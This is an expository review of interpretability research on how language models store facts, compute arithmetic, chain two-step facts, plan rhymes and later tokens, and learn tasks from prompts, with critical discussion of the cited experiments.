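The difference between the two kinds of factual question is the most informative result, because some of the questions were the same and only the supplied text differed. Accuracy also fell most on rare facts. It dropped by 78 per cent on questions about who runs which company, but hardly changed on questions about a country's largest city.

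Surprisingly, the edit impaired arithmetic. In one word problem about sheep, the edited model wrote the same steps as the original and correctly reached 20 + 80 + 160, but gave the total as 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues acknowledge that models may look up sums in memory or compute them with an exact procedure. The edit can't distinguish the two, because curvature shows how widely a component is used, and a procedure used only for arithmetic would look as flat as a memorised answer.

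The scores above 100 per cent also need some caution. In an example the researchers present as improved logic, the edited model correctly evaluated "False or not (True) and False" as "False", but it grouped the terms wrongly and evaluated one of them incorrectly. With its grouping, the final "and False" makes the answer False whatever comes before it, so the evaluation mistake didn't change the answer.

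### A direction between recall and reasoning

Hong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, looked for the same division in the activations. They had GPT-4o rate exam questions by how much reasoning each one required, and added sets of mathematical and trivia questions. Then they subtracted the average state at the end of a recall question from the average state at the end of a reasoning question:

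r = average x (reasoning) − average x (recall)

In four open models with 7 to 9 billion weights, a question's position along r separated the two groups and rose with GPT-4o's rating. Coding problems, which plausibly need both abilities, fell near the boundary.

To test whether the direction affects the answers, the researchers added a multiple of r to the state while a model worked on reasoning questions, and subtracted it for recall questions. Gemma 2 9B improved from 29.2 to 44.7 per cent on the reasoning-heavy exam questions, but only from 61.9 to 63.5 on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Mistral 7B gained about one point on each. On PopQA, a set of factual questions, the four models gained between 0.8 and 2.2 points. Subtracting r lowered scores more on a version of GSM8K with altered numbers than on the original. Hong and colleagues take this as a sign that the original problems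 were in the training data and the models were partly answering from memory.

The paper describes r as controlling a switch between two modes, but these gains are too uneven to support that claim. Reasoning questions also differ from trivia questions in their wording, regardless of how a model answers them. Nabi assembled 400 questions of the two kinds with similar lengths and found that a classifier given only the words sorted them with 96 per cent accuracy. Some of r may just encode the difference between mathematical vocabulary and the names of people and places.

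Nabi also compared Qwen3-0.6B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on word problems. In each model, a single direction separated the questions almost perfectly, but the two directions differed, with an average cosine similarity of about 0.45. This matters for methods such as the recent DiRL, which extracts a direction once and keeps using it during training. Nabi examined only one very small model and didn't test whether steering still worked after the reinforcement learning. The result is stronger evidence against relying on a fixed direction during training than against Hong and colleagues' experiments, because those didn't change the model's weights.

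### A transformer with a real lookup table

Cheng and colleagues, who work at the Chinese developer DeepSeek and at Peking University, approached the matter from the other side. If ordinary layers spend effort on imitating a lookup table, a model that has a real one should be able to put that effort to other uses. Their module, Engram, takes the last two or three tokens, turns them into row numbers with a fixed formula, and fetches the vectors stored in those rows. Leaving out a small smoothing step, it then updates the state by

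x ← x + α · W_V e

where e is the fetched material and α is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on how well e fits the current state. The model can therefore ignore an entry that doesn't suit the context. In the samples that the researchers show, α was high at the ends of fixed expressions such as "Alexander the Great", "By the way" and "Princess of Wales". The table sees at most three tokens, so attention still has to connect that last phrase with "Diana".

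The comparison model was a mixture-of-experts model with 27 billion weights. In such a model, each feed-forward layer consists of many separate blocks, and a router picks a few for each token. The Engram version had 55 selectable blocks per layer instead of 72, and the 5.7 billion weights this freed were used for Engram tables in layers 2 and 15 of 30. Both versions had the same total size, were trained on the same text and activated the same number of weights per token.

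The version with tables did better on nearly everything, but unexpectedly, it gained more on reasoning and mathematics than on factual questions. It scored 50.7 per cent on the trivia questions of TriviaQA, against 48.8 for the ordinary model, and 19.4 against 19.2 on PopQA. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, it scored 55.9 against 50.9, and on competition mathematics 30.7 against 28.3. In a test of retrieving several items hidden in a long text, a version whose training was stopped early, so that its loss matched the ordinary model's, scored 97.0 against 84.2.

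Cheng and colleagues explain this by depth. An ordinary model needs about six layers to assemble "Diana, Princess of Wales", and a table can do part of that work in one step, which leaves more layers for the rest of the computation. They found that the states after layer 5 of the Engram model most resembled those after about layer 12 of the ordinary one, and that the Engram model's intermediate predictions approached its final ones sooner. These similarity measurements make the explanation plausible, but no experiment showed that the model used the spare layers for reasoning.

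With the tables switched off, the finished model kept only 29 per cent of its score on TriviaQA but 93 per cent of its score on a reading test. It had never run without the tables in training, so some of the loss may come from the disruption itself. Adding the tables had improved TriviaQA by less than two points, so the ordinary model must have stored in its feed-forward blocks most of the facts that this model stored in its tables.

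In smaller models, Cheng and colleagues varied how much of the spare capacity, meaning the weights unused for any given token, went to the tables. Predictions were best with 20 to 25 per cent. Plain tables indexed by two or three tokens could replace about 60 per cent of that capacity, and the model still did roughly as well as one with no tables. Above that share, predictions got worse because the model had too few blocks left for work that depends on the rest of the text.

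## Procedures run within a single forward pass

Deleting rarely used weights made a language model worse at arithmetic, but Merullo and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had been looking up sums or calculating them. To find out, researchers have to follow a calculation through the layers and work out what each step does. They have done this most completely for a small network that can only add.

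### Addition on a clock face

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer to add numbers modulo 113. This is addition on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30 per cent of the 12,769 (113²) possible pairs of numbers and eventually got nearly all the others right, so it can't have relied on memorised sums.

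The researchers worked out its method from the weights:

1. The embedding table turns each number a into cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 for some whole number k. This places the number on a circle, and a larger k takes it round the circle faster.
2. The attention and feed-forward layers combine the positions of a and b into the position of their sum:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa) cos(wb) − sin(wa) sin(wb)

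   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa) cos(wb) + cos(wa) sin(wb)

3. The output weights compare this position with that of every candidate answer c:

   cos(w(a + b − c)) = cos(w(a + b)) cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b)) sin(wc)

4. The network does this for five values of k (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52) and adds up the results to get the score of c.

The expression in step 3 equals 1 for the correct answer and is smaller for every other candidate, but on a single frequency some wrong candidates score almost as high. With k = 14, a candidate that is 8 too high has gone 14 × 8 = 112 steps round a circle of 113, almost a full turn, so it scores 0.998. The other frequencies put that candidate elsewhere on their circles, where it scores lower. If all five frequencies counted equally, its total would be about 1.4, against 5 for the correct answer.

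Nanda and colleagues tested this account by removing parts of the calculation. Removing any of the five frequencies from the output scores made the predictions much worse. Removing everything except the five reduced the loss by 70 per cent, so the rest of the network's output was slightly harmful noise. Of the 512 neurons in the feed-forward layer, 433 could each be described well by a single frequency.

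For the first 1,400 passes through the training data, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. Over the next 8,000 passes, its answers on those pairs depended more and more on the frequencies, but it still did badly on new pairs. During this period, its weights held both the memorised answers and the circular method. Accuracy on new pairs jumped only after that, while the network was losing its memorised answers. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking. Here it depended on weight decay, a penalty on large weights, because the circular method uses smaller weights than memorisation does. Without that penalty or a similar one, the network never generalised.

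Small networks don't always learn the same method, even for this task. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) recounts earlier findings that changing the training settings could produce a qualitatively different mechanism. According to *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026), networks that had learned multiplication seemed to use every frequency at once only because researchers had analysed them with a tool suited to addition.

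We can turn multiplication modulo a prime into addition by writing each number as a power. Modulo 7, for example, the powers of 3 are 3, 2, 6, 4, 5 and 1. To multiply 2 (which is 3²) by 6 (which is 3³), we add the exponents and get 3⁵, which is 5. Ordinary multiplication gives the same answer, since 12 leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 7. When we order the numbers by their exponents, we again find that the network uses only a few frequencies. So a mechanism can look like a jumble of unrelated rules just because nobody has found the right way to describe it yet.

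### Three accounts of ordinary addition

That possibility matters for large language models, where researchers disagree about how even two-digit addition works. In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) concluded that models use a "bag of heuristics". They gave four models prompts such as "226 − 68 =" and used activation patching to find the components that affected the answer. A few attention heads copied the numbers and the operation to the last position, where feed-forward layers in the second half of the network produced the answer.

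In Llama 3 8B, about 200 neurons in each of 16 layers were enough to perform most of the computation for any one arithmetic operation. Many responded to simple patterns, such as a number being even or falling within a certain range. One neuron was active when the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and it raised the scores of the numbers in that range. An automatic procedure matched 91 per cent of the important neurons to at least one such pattern.

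If these rules produce the answers, removing one should mainly affect the problems it covers. Nikankin and colleagues found that it did, although accuracy on those problems fell from 95% by an average of only 29 percentage points, because other rules still supported the right answer. Accuracy fell much further when they removed neurons from several of the rules that applied to a problem. The problems the model got wrong were covered by slightly more rules than the ones it got right, although the researchers had expected that it might fail where too few rules applied. On the failed problems, the neurons gave the correct answer less total support, for example because a neuron for even numbers stayed inactive on some even numbers.

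The heuristics also developed differently from the modular network's algorithm. Pythia 6.9B gradually added rules of the kind it ended up with, from the first saved version that was good at arithmetic to the end of training. The researchers found no sign that these rules had replaced an earlier mechanism.

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined some of the same models and reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They found that the state at a number's position places it on several circles at once, on which numbers repeat every 2, 5, 10 or 100 steps, and also along a straight line. A circle combined with a line makes a helix. For 36, the circle with period 10 gives the last digit, and the line gives the approximate size. The whole description needs only nine terms:

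a, and cos(2πa/T) and sin(2πa/T) for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

To test whether the model uses this helix, they ran GPT-J, an open model from 2021, on one sum and inserted the state for a number from another sum. At the most effective layer, the real state raised the score of the other sum's answer by 8.3. A reconstruction from the nine helix terms raised it by 7.2, while a nine-term polynomial raised it by only 3.1. A helix fitted to the numbers in a random order had no effect.

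GPT-J then appears to add in stages. Attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, bring the helices for both numbers to the last position. Feed-forward layers 14 to 18 use them to build a helix for the sum, and later layers convert it into the answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark call this the clock algorithm, after the method in the modular network. But they couldn't find the step in which the model multiplies sines by cosines, so they don't know how it combines the two helices into the helix for the sum.

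In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. They replaced the feed-forward layers with an approximate copy made of 30 million features that are easier to interpret, and mapped which features influenced which others. They found two parallel paths. On one, features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 activated a feature for a sum near 92. On the other, features for numbers ending in 6 and in 9 activated one for a sum ending in 5. The model combined the two results to get 95.

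The last-digit path uses a lookup, since the weights store the fact that 6 and 9 give a 5. But the method has no step for carrying the one, because the approximate sum already includes the extra ten. At least in two-digit sums, the model avoids a discrete step of the kind Chollet expected neural networks to find difficult. The method works only if the approximate path is accurate enough. With a final digit of 5, an estimate of 92 leads to 95, but an estimate of 88 would be closer to 85. We would therefore expect this method to produce errors of exactly ten.

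The model also uses the stored entries outside arithmetic problems. The feature for 6 plus 9 was active when the model had to predict the year in a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, so the year for volume 36 is 1959 + 36 = 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced this feature with the one for 9 plus 9, the model wrote 1998 instead. In "(4 + 5) * 3", features for 4 + 5 pushed the model towards answering 9, but other features indicated that a multiplication was still to come, and the model answered 27. The prompt therefore determines how the model uses the output of these fixed entries.

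| Account | Models | Problems | What the researchers examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nikankin and colleagues | Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Four operations on numbers that each form one token (up to 1,000 in Llama 3 8B) | Single neurons |
| Kantamneni and Tegmark | GPT-J, Pythia 6.9B, Llama 3.1 8B (80.5, 77.2 and 98.0 per cent correct) | All 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 | The state at each position, then heads and neurons |
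| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Sums of numbers from 0 to 99 | Features and the connections between them |

### Where the accounts conflict

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. If one neuron reads the circle with period 10 and another reads the line, the first will respond to sums with a particular last digit and the second to sums above a certain size. These look like two unrelated rules when the neurons are examined one by one, but the state shows that both neurons read the same helix. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that 1 per cent of GPT-J's neurons were enough for it to complete 80 per cent of its prompts. When they replaced the inputs to these neurons with values calculated from helices for a, b and a + b, the model kept about three-quarters of the performance it had with the real values.

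Nikankin and colleagues accept that models represent numbers with repeating patterns of this kind, but consider these patterns only part of the mechanism. The disagreement is over whether the model first computes one representation of the sum, which later layers then read, or whether many neurons support the answer independently. In GPT-J, some layers build the helix and others read it, which favours the first view. The helix works less well beyond addition and subtraction. For whole-number division, multiplication by 1.5 and a simple equation, nine directions chosen only to capture the most variation in the states worked better. Nikankin and colleagues likewise found that about 45 per cent of the neurons important for each operation were important only for that operation.

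The lookup in Claude may also suggest the step missing from the clock account. A model could represent last digits on a circle and still use stored entries to get 5 from 6 and 9, without any trigonometric identity. The representation would then look like a clock, the operation would be a small table, and the individual neurons would look like heuristics. This would reconcile the three accounts, but it combines results from different models, and even GPT-J and Llama may not add in the same way. Kantamneni and Tegmark found that the helix for the sum had less influence in Llama 3.1 8B, the most accurate of their three models.

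There are only 10,000 sums to learn, so a model could answer accurately from a stored table. The evidence that it computes the sums is that its answers changed when researchers replaced the intermediate values.

### Facts in two steps

The same method can show whether a model combines two facts or recalls a ready-made answer. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", which it completed with "Austin". The model could have first worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled the capital of Texas. It could also have learned to link Dallas directly to Austin, because the two often appear in the same texts.

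The model used both an intermediate step and a weaker, parallel shortcut to reach "Austin". Features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for naming a capital to support that answer. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features and led the model to name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital stopped it from naming one.

The strongest test changed only the intermediate step. In the Dallas prompt, the researchers suppressed the features for Texas and activated features for California taken from a prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento", which a stored link from Dallas to Austin could not have produced. For places that aren't US states, the researchers had to activate the inserted features more strongly to change the answer.

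One successful trace can't show how often this happens. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that the cases they present are a biased sample. In later Claude models, J-space swaps such as "spider" for "ant" changed the answer to most of the two-step prompts tested, which gives some idea of the frequency.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues studied the failures more systematically in earlier open models in *Hopping Too Late* (2024). They assembled 82,020 questions such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model must get from the song to John Lennon and from him to Yoko Ono. To exclude shortcuts, they also tried the question without the song ("The spouse of the performer is") and without the first relation ("The spouse of Imagine is"). They discarded the question for any model that answered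 either version correctly, which removed 10 to 14 per cent of the questions for each of six models.

They then searched the states for the two names, using the method that showed when a model had identified Diana. They found the intermediate name at the end of "Imagine", usually in the earlier layers, in 46 to 75 per cent of the questions the models answered correctly. The final answer appeared at the last position, in later layers. In Llama 2 13B, which has 40 layers, the intermediate name first appeared at layer 8 on average, and the final answer at layer 17.

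Because layers run in a fixed order, a model can store two facts and still fail to combine them. If facts about people's spouses are stored in layer 10 and the model identifies John Lennon only in layer 12, it can no longer use layer 10 to look up his wife. It would need a second copy of the fact in a later layer.

To test this, Biran and colleagues took questions where a model gave each fact correctly when asked separately but failed on the combination. They copied a state from a later layer back to the same position in an earlier one, so that it passed through the layers in between a second time. In between 32 and 66 per cent of the failures, depending on the model and position, copying between at least one pair of layers produced the right answer.

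These percentages are an upper limit on what the technique could repair, because the researchers counted a question as solved if any pair of layers worked. Their direct measurements of lateness are less convincing. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model succeeded and at layer 11.9 when it failed. But in Llama 2 13B and Pythia 6.9B, it appeared slightly earlier in the failures. A late first step is probably one of several causes of failure.

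Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, found a much larger gap between knowing facts and combining them. They trained six open models with 1 to 8 billion weights on biomedical and academic facts, almost none of which the models knew beforehand. Two of the facts were that embryos express the gene IGFBP3 and that the drug mecasermin targets that gene. The test question was which drug targets genes expressed in embryos.

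After training, the models recalled between 97 and 99.8 per cent of individual facts but answered only 5 to 18 per cent of questions that chained two of them. When the researchers copied the state for the starting item (here "embryo") from one layer to another, choosing the layers that worked best, accuracy on the chained questions rose to between 18 and 54 per cent. The information was therefore often present in the model, but in a layer where the rest of the computation couldn't use it. Dai and colleagues think it stays there because training changes the weights very little once the model can recite the fact. They also trained models to make the state in a middle layer resemble the one in a deeper layer. This nearly doubled a Qwen 2.5 model's accuracy on chained questions, without any copying at test time.

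These results don't mean that larger models chain only a tenth of the facts they know. The facts were new, and each appeared in a narrow form during training, whereas Dallas and Texas appear in many contexts in a model's training text. The model scored much higher, between 77 and 98 per cent, on questions that asked for an item common to two facts, but it could often get these right by recalling either fact, because each one alone gave the same answer.

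Models can sometimes solve mathematics problems, too, without writing the intermediate steps. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) cut off the written reasoning of three models at different points and made them answer immediately. With no written reasoning, the largest model, with 32 billion weights, solved about a fifth of a set of school word problems in languages such as English and French. On competition problems, models of every size rarely answered correctly when cut off early. The school problems are an old public set, and Liu and colleagues found signs that the models had partly memorised them, so the largest model probably worked out fewer than a fifth internally.

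### A board, or many local rules

A two-step question has one intermediate value, but a model may need to track dozens in a board game. In 2022, Li and colleagues trained a transformer to predict legal moves in Othello and argued that it had developed an internal representation of the board. According to Nikankin and colleagues, jylin and others later argued that the same kind of model predicts moves using many heuristics.

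These claims are compatible because the model could use local rules to compute its representation of the board. In Othello, a player captures a line of the opponent's discs by enclosing it between two of their own. A local rule might be that a disc has changed colour if the latest move enclosed it along a row. If the model has enough such rules, their combined output can represent the whole board, and further rules can use that representation to find the legal moves. Nikankin and colleagues think that heuristics would be enough to play legal moves reliably in a board game, but that no heuristic is likely to cover all of arithmetic. An Othello board has only 64 squares, so a large but finite collection of rules could cover every position.

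### When enough heuristics make an algorithm

Such a collection of heuristics and the modular network's algorithm both add up small contributions, so that feature doesn't distinguish them. Each of the network's five frequencies gives some wrong answers almost as much support as the right one, and only their sum is reliable. The difference is that all five apply the same formula to every pair of numbers. Once training has fixed the frequencies and the positions of the numbers on the circles, the formula determines the answer even for pairs the network has never seen. A neuron that supports answers between 150 and 180 doesn't determine what the model does with 880.

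The difference should therefore show in the errors a model makes outside its training range. Suppose a model has trained only on sums below 500 and we ask it for 620 + 265. If it uses rules about last digits and separate rules for ranges of answers, the last-digit rules should still work, because last digits repeat. But no range rule covers answers near 885, so we would expect an answer that ends in 5 but is the wrong size. A model that uses column addition would answer 885, and its accuracy would not fall simply because the answer was larger than any in training.

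None of the three accounts of ordinary addition rests on such a test. All three models Kantamneni and Tegmark examined did worse on the larger numbers between 0 and 99, which suggests something less uniform than an exact algorithm, but those numbers were within the training range. GPT-J's representation of numbers also changes abruptly at 100, so the line that indicates size for two-digit numbers does not simply continue past 99. Testing much larger numbers would also be difficult because GPT-J has single tokens only for numbers up to 361. Beyond that, it has to combine several tokens and may need a different procedure. A fair test would train a model on all the individual numbers but withhold every sum above a certain size.

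Even the modular network has passed only an easier test, on new pairs of numbers that had each appeared in training. Each number has its own row in the embedding table, and training has to place that row on the circles before the formula can use it. If one of the 113 numbers had never appeared in training, the network could not have added it to anything.

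## Preparing for tokens not yet written

When an induction head continues "lamp orbit seven glue lamp orbit", it relies on a record at "seven" that the previous token was "orbit". In random text, that record doesn't help predict "glue", the token after "seven", and becomes useful only when "orbit" appears again. Training scores a model only on its next-token predictions, so it may seem odd that a model learns to compute something at one position that helps only at a later one.

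The explanation lies in how training adjusts the weights. Every position i in a training text has its own loss ℓᵢ, and training lowers the sum of these losses. To do so it computes a gradient, which shows how the sum would change if any number in the model changed slightly. For the state x(i) at position i, the gradient is

∂ℓᵢ/∂x(i) + Σⱼ>ᵢ ∂ℓⱼ/∂x(i)

The first term rewards anything that improves the prediction of the next token. The sum appears because later positions read keys and values computed from x(i), so a change at position i can also lower the loss at position j.

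Training can therefore reward work done for later tokens, but a later position may also benefit from work the model would have done anyway. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call these two cases pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In pre-caching, the model computes something irrelevant to the next token because it is likely to help later. Breadcrumbs are features that help with the next token and happen to help later as well. For example, in "Bolivia exports mostly", recognising a country helps to predict "exports", and a later position can use the same information to predict "gas". A probe might be able to predict later tokens from an earlier state in both cases, so a successful probe doesn't distinguish between them.

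### Training without the later reward

To separate pre-caching from breadcrumbs, Wu and colleagues used "myopic" training, which removes from the gradient the effect of earlier states on the loss at later positions. Each position can still read earlier ones and learns how to read them. A myopic model can therefore use breadcrumbs, but training never rewards it for pre-caching. The difference in loss between a myopic model and a normal one shows how much pre-caching helps.

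They first tried a task designed to require preparing for later tokens. At each of 64 positions, a two-layer transformer received a random number x and the result of a coin toss that came up heads with probability p. On tails it had to return x, and on heads it had to return the sum of sin(10x′) over the ten preceding numbers x′. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a single layer, but the task is easy if every position computes its own sine in the first layer and the second layer adds them up. Each position's sine is useful only for answers at later positions.

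The normal models learned this method, and a linear probe could recover each position's sine after the first layer. Their normalised loss was between 0.003 and 0.096, depending on p. The myopic models' loss was between 0.97 and 1.26, where 1.26 is the loss of a model that always outputs zero. When p was 0.01, about 90 per cent of the sines (0.99¹⁰) were not needed at any later position, but the normal model computed them anyway.

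The effect was much smaller in language. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2 small from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The loss was 3.28 nats with normal training, 3.40 with myopic training, and 5.33 for a version that couldn't read earlier positions. The myopic model kept about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading earlier text. It did slightly better than the normal model at the start of a text, where there is little earlier computation to use, but worse after that.

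In the Pythia models, the gap widened steadily from 70 million weights to 2.8 billion, which suggests that larger models pre-cache more. However, these models were too large to train from scratch, so the researchers took pretrained ones and briefly trained them further with either the normal or the myopic method. Part of the gap may therefore exist because the models had not fully adjusted to myopic training. The 64-token sequences also limited how far ahead the models could prepare.

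### Three routes for the training signal

Using the same weights at every position can also give a transformer features that don't help with the next token. If a feature is useful at position 40, training strengthens the weights that compute it, and the model then computes it at position 5 as well. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, call this circuit sharing. For a given state, they split the gradient into a direct part, which passes through that state to the next token's loss, a pre-cached part, which passes through it to later losses, and a shared part, which doesn't pass through it. They then repeated the training of small models with the same data in the same order and measured how far each part moved a feature towards its final form.

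This helps explain the Othello model's representation of the board. Some squares don't affect which moves are legal next, and probes recovered those squares less accurately than the others. The pre-cached and shared parts of the gradient both pushed the model to represent these squares, while the direct part had no clear effect. The model therefore learned something about them even though it was trained only to name the next legal move.

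Small models trained on children's stories depended on pre-caching far more than GPT-2 had. Their loss was 2.53 with normal training and 3.29 with myopic training. Grammatical features were about equally easy to recover from the normal and myopic models, so the models needed pre-caching for something other than simple syntax. The comparison with GPT-2 isn't exact, because Rofin and colleagues describe a stricter form of myopic training that, unlike Wu's, stopped later losses from training the matrices that produce earlier keys and values. This may account for some of the larger gap.

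Gemma 2, here in a version with 2 billion weights, was too expensive to retrain, so Rofin and colleagues estimated the balance from the finished model. They removed one feature at one position and measured how much the model's predictions changed. If d₁ is the change in the probabilities for the next token, and d₂, d₃ and so on are the changes for the tokens after it, the measure is

Q = (d₂ + d₃ + …) / d₁

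A feature with a high Q matters mainly to later tokens, as we would expect of a pre-cached feature. Features with a very high or very low Q were often related to code and other formal text.

If pre-caching explains why later tokens can be predicted from an earlier state, features with a high Q should be the most useful for predicting them. The researchers trained linear maps to predict tokens up to five places further ahead and checked which directions in the state these maps relied on. At every distance, the higher a feature's Q, the less the maps tended to rely on it. The researchers regard this as strong evidence for breadcrumbs.

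It is strong evidence against treating every successful forecast as a sign of planning. But removing a feature with a high Q changes later predictions by definition, so these features do prepare for later tokens in some way. They may contribute to later predictions without indicating any particular word. For example, the record at "seven" that "orbit" came before it wouldn't help a linear map forecast the next five tokens. Q also describes only the finished model, and a feature that now serves later tokens may have developed for another reason. A correlation over general text also can't rule out planning in the few places where planning is needed, such as the end of a line in a poem.

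### A rhyme chosen at the line break

In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for candidate rhymes, including "rabbit", were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line, rather than only at the end, where the rhyme was needed.

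When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features there, the model often chose another rhyme, as in "His hunger was a powerful habit". The comparison with a starving animal disappeared too, even though it comes before the rhyme. When the researchers inserted "green" instead, the model ended the line with "green", which doesn't rhyme. The same kind of intervention at other positions did not redirect the ending.

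Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, use these two effects to define planning. A model plans if its internal representation of a later word causes it to write both that word and a context that leads up to it. The definition excludes a model that only prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on, since this requires no planning even though a probe could predict the output many tokens ahead.

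### Rhymes in open models

Lindsey and colleagues had only a few examples, all from one closed model. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, tested 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion weights. They took the average state at the end of lines rhyming with "pain", subtracted the average for lines rhyming with "sick", and added the difference to the state at one token of a new couplet. In every model, adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme of the second line. It also changed words before the rhyme. After a line ending in "brick", Gemma 2 9B wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick", but with the difference added it favoured "enduring sun and rain".

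If planning means choosing the rhyme before starting the line, Maar and colleagues go too far in concluding that implicit planning is universal, even in models with a billion weights. Altering the state of the previous line's last word in an early layer is much like replacing that word in the prompt. Later positions can still attend to it, so the model might not work out a rhyme until near the end of the new line. The line break is a better place to test for an early choice, and changes there had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B.

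With activation patching, Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, found much the same. They replaced the states at one token, in all layers, with those from a line that ended in a different word, and counted how often the second line then rhymed with that word:

| Model | Replaced at the last word (%) | Replaced at the line break (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |
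| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |

Probes could also predict the coming rhyme word from the line break in Qwen and Llama, but those models evidently didn't use that information. The Llama result also shows that size alone doesn't make a model choose a rhyme early. In Gemma 3 27B, five attention heads in layers 28 and 30 carry the information from the last word to the line break. Replacing their contribution alone had about 90 per cent of the effect of replacing the whole state in the most effective layer.

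These figures come from only five pairs of prompts. The test also accepted any word with the new rhyme, so the five heads may carry only the sound the line has to end on. Claude, by contrast, seems to have selected specific words.

Hanna and Ameisen found little planning of whole lines in Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion weights, although the larger ones rhymed more than half the time. They did find planning over a very short distance. To complete "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to choose between "a" and "an" before it writes "accountant". The 14-billion-weight model chose "an" in over 80 per cent of the cases that needed it, while the two smallest always chose "a". Features for "accountant" were already active at the word "is", and switching such features off made the model less likely to write "an". This effect was much weaker when the researchers held all other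 features fixed, so most of it passed through separate features for the article.

### The next paragraph

A paragraph break might hold a plan for more than one word. Pochinkov, Volkova and colleagues (2025), in *Parascopes*, tried to read the next paragraph from the states at that single token in Llama 3.2 3B. In one method, they copied the states into a prompt that contained nothing but a paragraph break and let the model write. In the other, they trained a linear map from the states to a vector that a separate decoder turns into text. They then compared the results with the paragraph the model had originally written, on a scale where 1 means a perfect match:

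| What the text came from | Average similarity |
|---|---|
| An empty prompt | 0.20 |
| States copied into an empty prompt | 0.43 |
| The first five tokens of the paragraph | 0.50 |
| The linear map and decoder | 0.55 |
| The whole preceding text | 0.82 |

The state at the break is therefore about as informative as the paragraph's first five tokens. It reveals the topic better than the contents. The linear map produced text on at least a related subject 76 per cent of the time, but matched moderately specific details only 3 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent for the copied states. An attempt to recover an outline of the whole document from the end of the prompt did worse, except in identifying the general subject.

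In Gemma 2 9B, text generated from states just before the paragraph break had an average similarity of 0.12 to the second paragraph, and this rose to 0.48 at the break. The model seems to prepare each paragraph only when it reaches that paragraph.

Copying the states into an empty prompt shows that they can determine a topic when the model has no other information about it. In the original text, the model could also have read the topic from earlier positions, and Pochinkov and colleagues do not establish how much it relied on the state at the break. Their prompts also listed topics to cover, so that state may hold little more than the next item in the instructions, which the model would have selected rather than devised.

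### A new plan or a familiar ending

The same doubt applies to the rhyme. Nothing in the prompt explains how to write a couplet, so the general method of choosing a rhyme and writing towards it must come from the weights. The link between "grab it" and "rabbit" may be stored there too. As it writes, the model assembles a particular line that leads to a particular word. The experiment with "green" is the best evidence that it can do this for a word it wouldn't normally choose, although writing a sentence that ends in a given word may itself be a skill learned in training.

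A useful intervention would stop every position in the second line from attending to the last word of the first, while still letting them attend to the line break. If the second line still rhymed, the model would have to be using what it had stored at the break. This would only show where the plan is stored. Testing whether a model can form a plan without a familiar pattern would require a rule that no existing poem follows.

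Suppose the prompt requires the second line to end with an animal whose name begins with the last letter of the first line. After "She walked alone beneath the moon", the model might prepare "newt". Researchers could then run the model on the same line with a different rule, which uses the first letter of the line's last word, and copy the states at the words that give this rule into the original run. If the candidate at the line break changed from "newt" to something like "mouse", and the words leading up to the animal changed too, the model must have computed its target from the rule. If no animal candidate became active until the last word, even though the model followed the rule correctly, its early choice of "rabbit" probably depended on its familiarity with couplets.

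## Tasks learned from the prompt

A prompt can also convey a rule without stating it. Given "France → Paris, Japan → Tokyo, Peru →", a language model answers "Lima". Researchers call it in-context learning when a model improves at a task from examples in the prompt while its weights stay the same. Despite the name, the examples may only indicate which familiar task the user wants, rather than teach the model something.

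When a prompt pairs countries with their capitals, the examples supply at most the relation between the two. Nothing about France or Japan implies that the capital of Peru is Lima, so that fact must come from the weights.

### One vector for the whole task

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, tested whether a model condenses its examples into a description of the task. For capitals, their procedure works like this:

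1. Give the model the examples followed by an unrelated query, such as "Kenya →", and save the state at the last arrow after one of the middle layers.
2. Run the model on "Peru →" alone, without any examples.
3. Replace the state at the arrow, in the same layer, with the saved one, and let the remaining layers finish.

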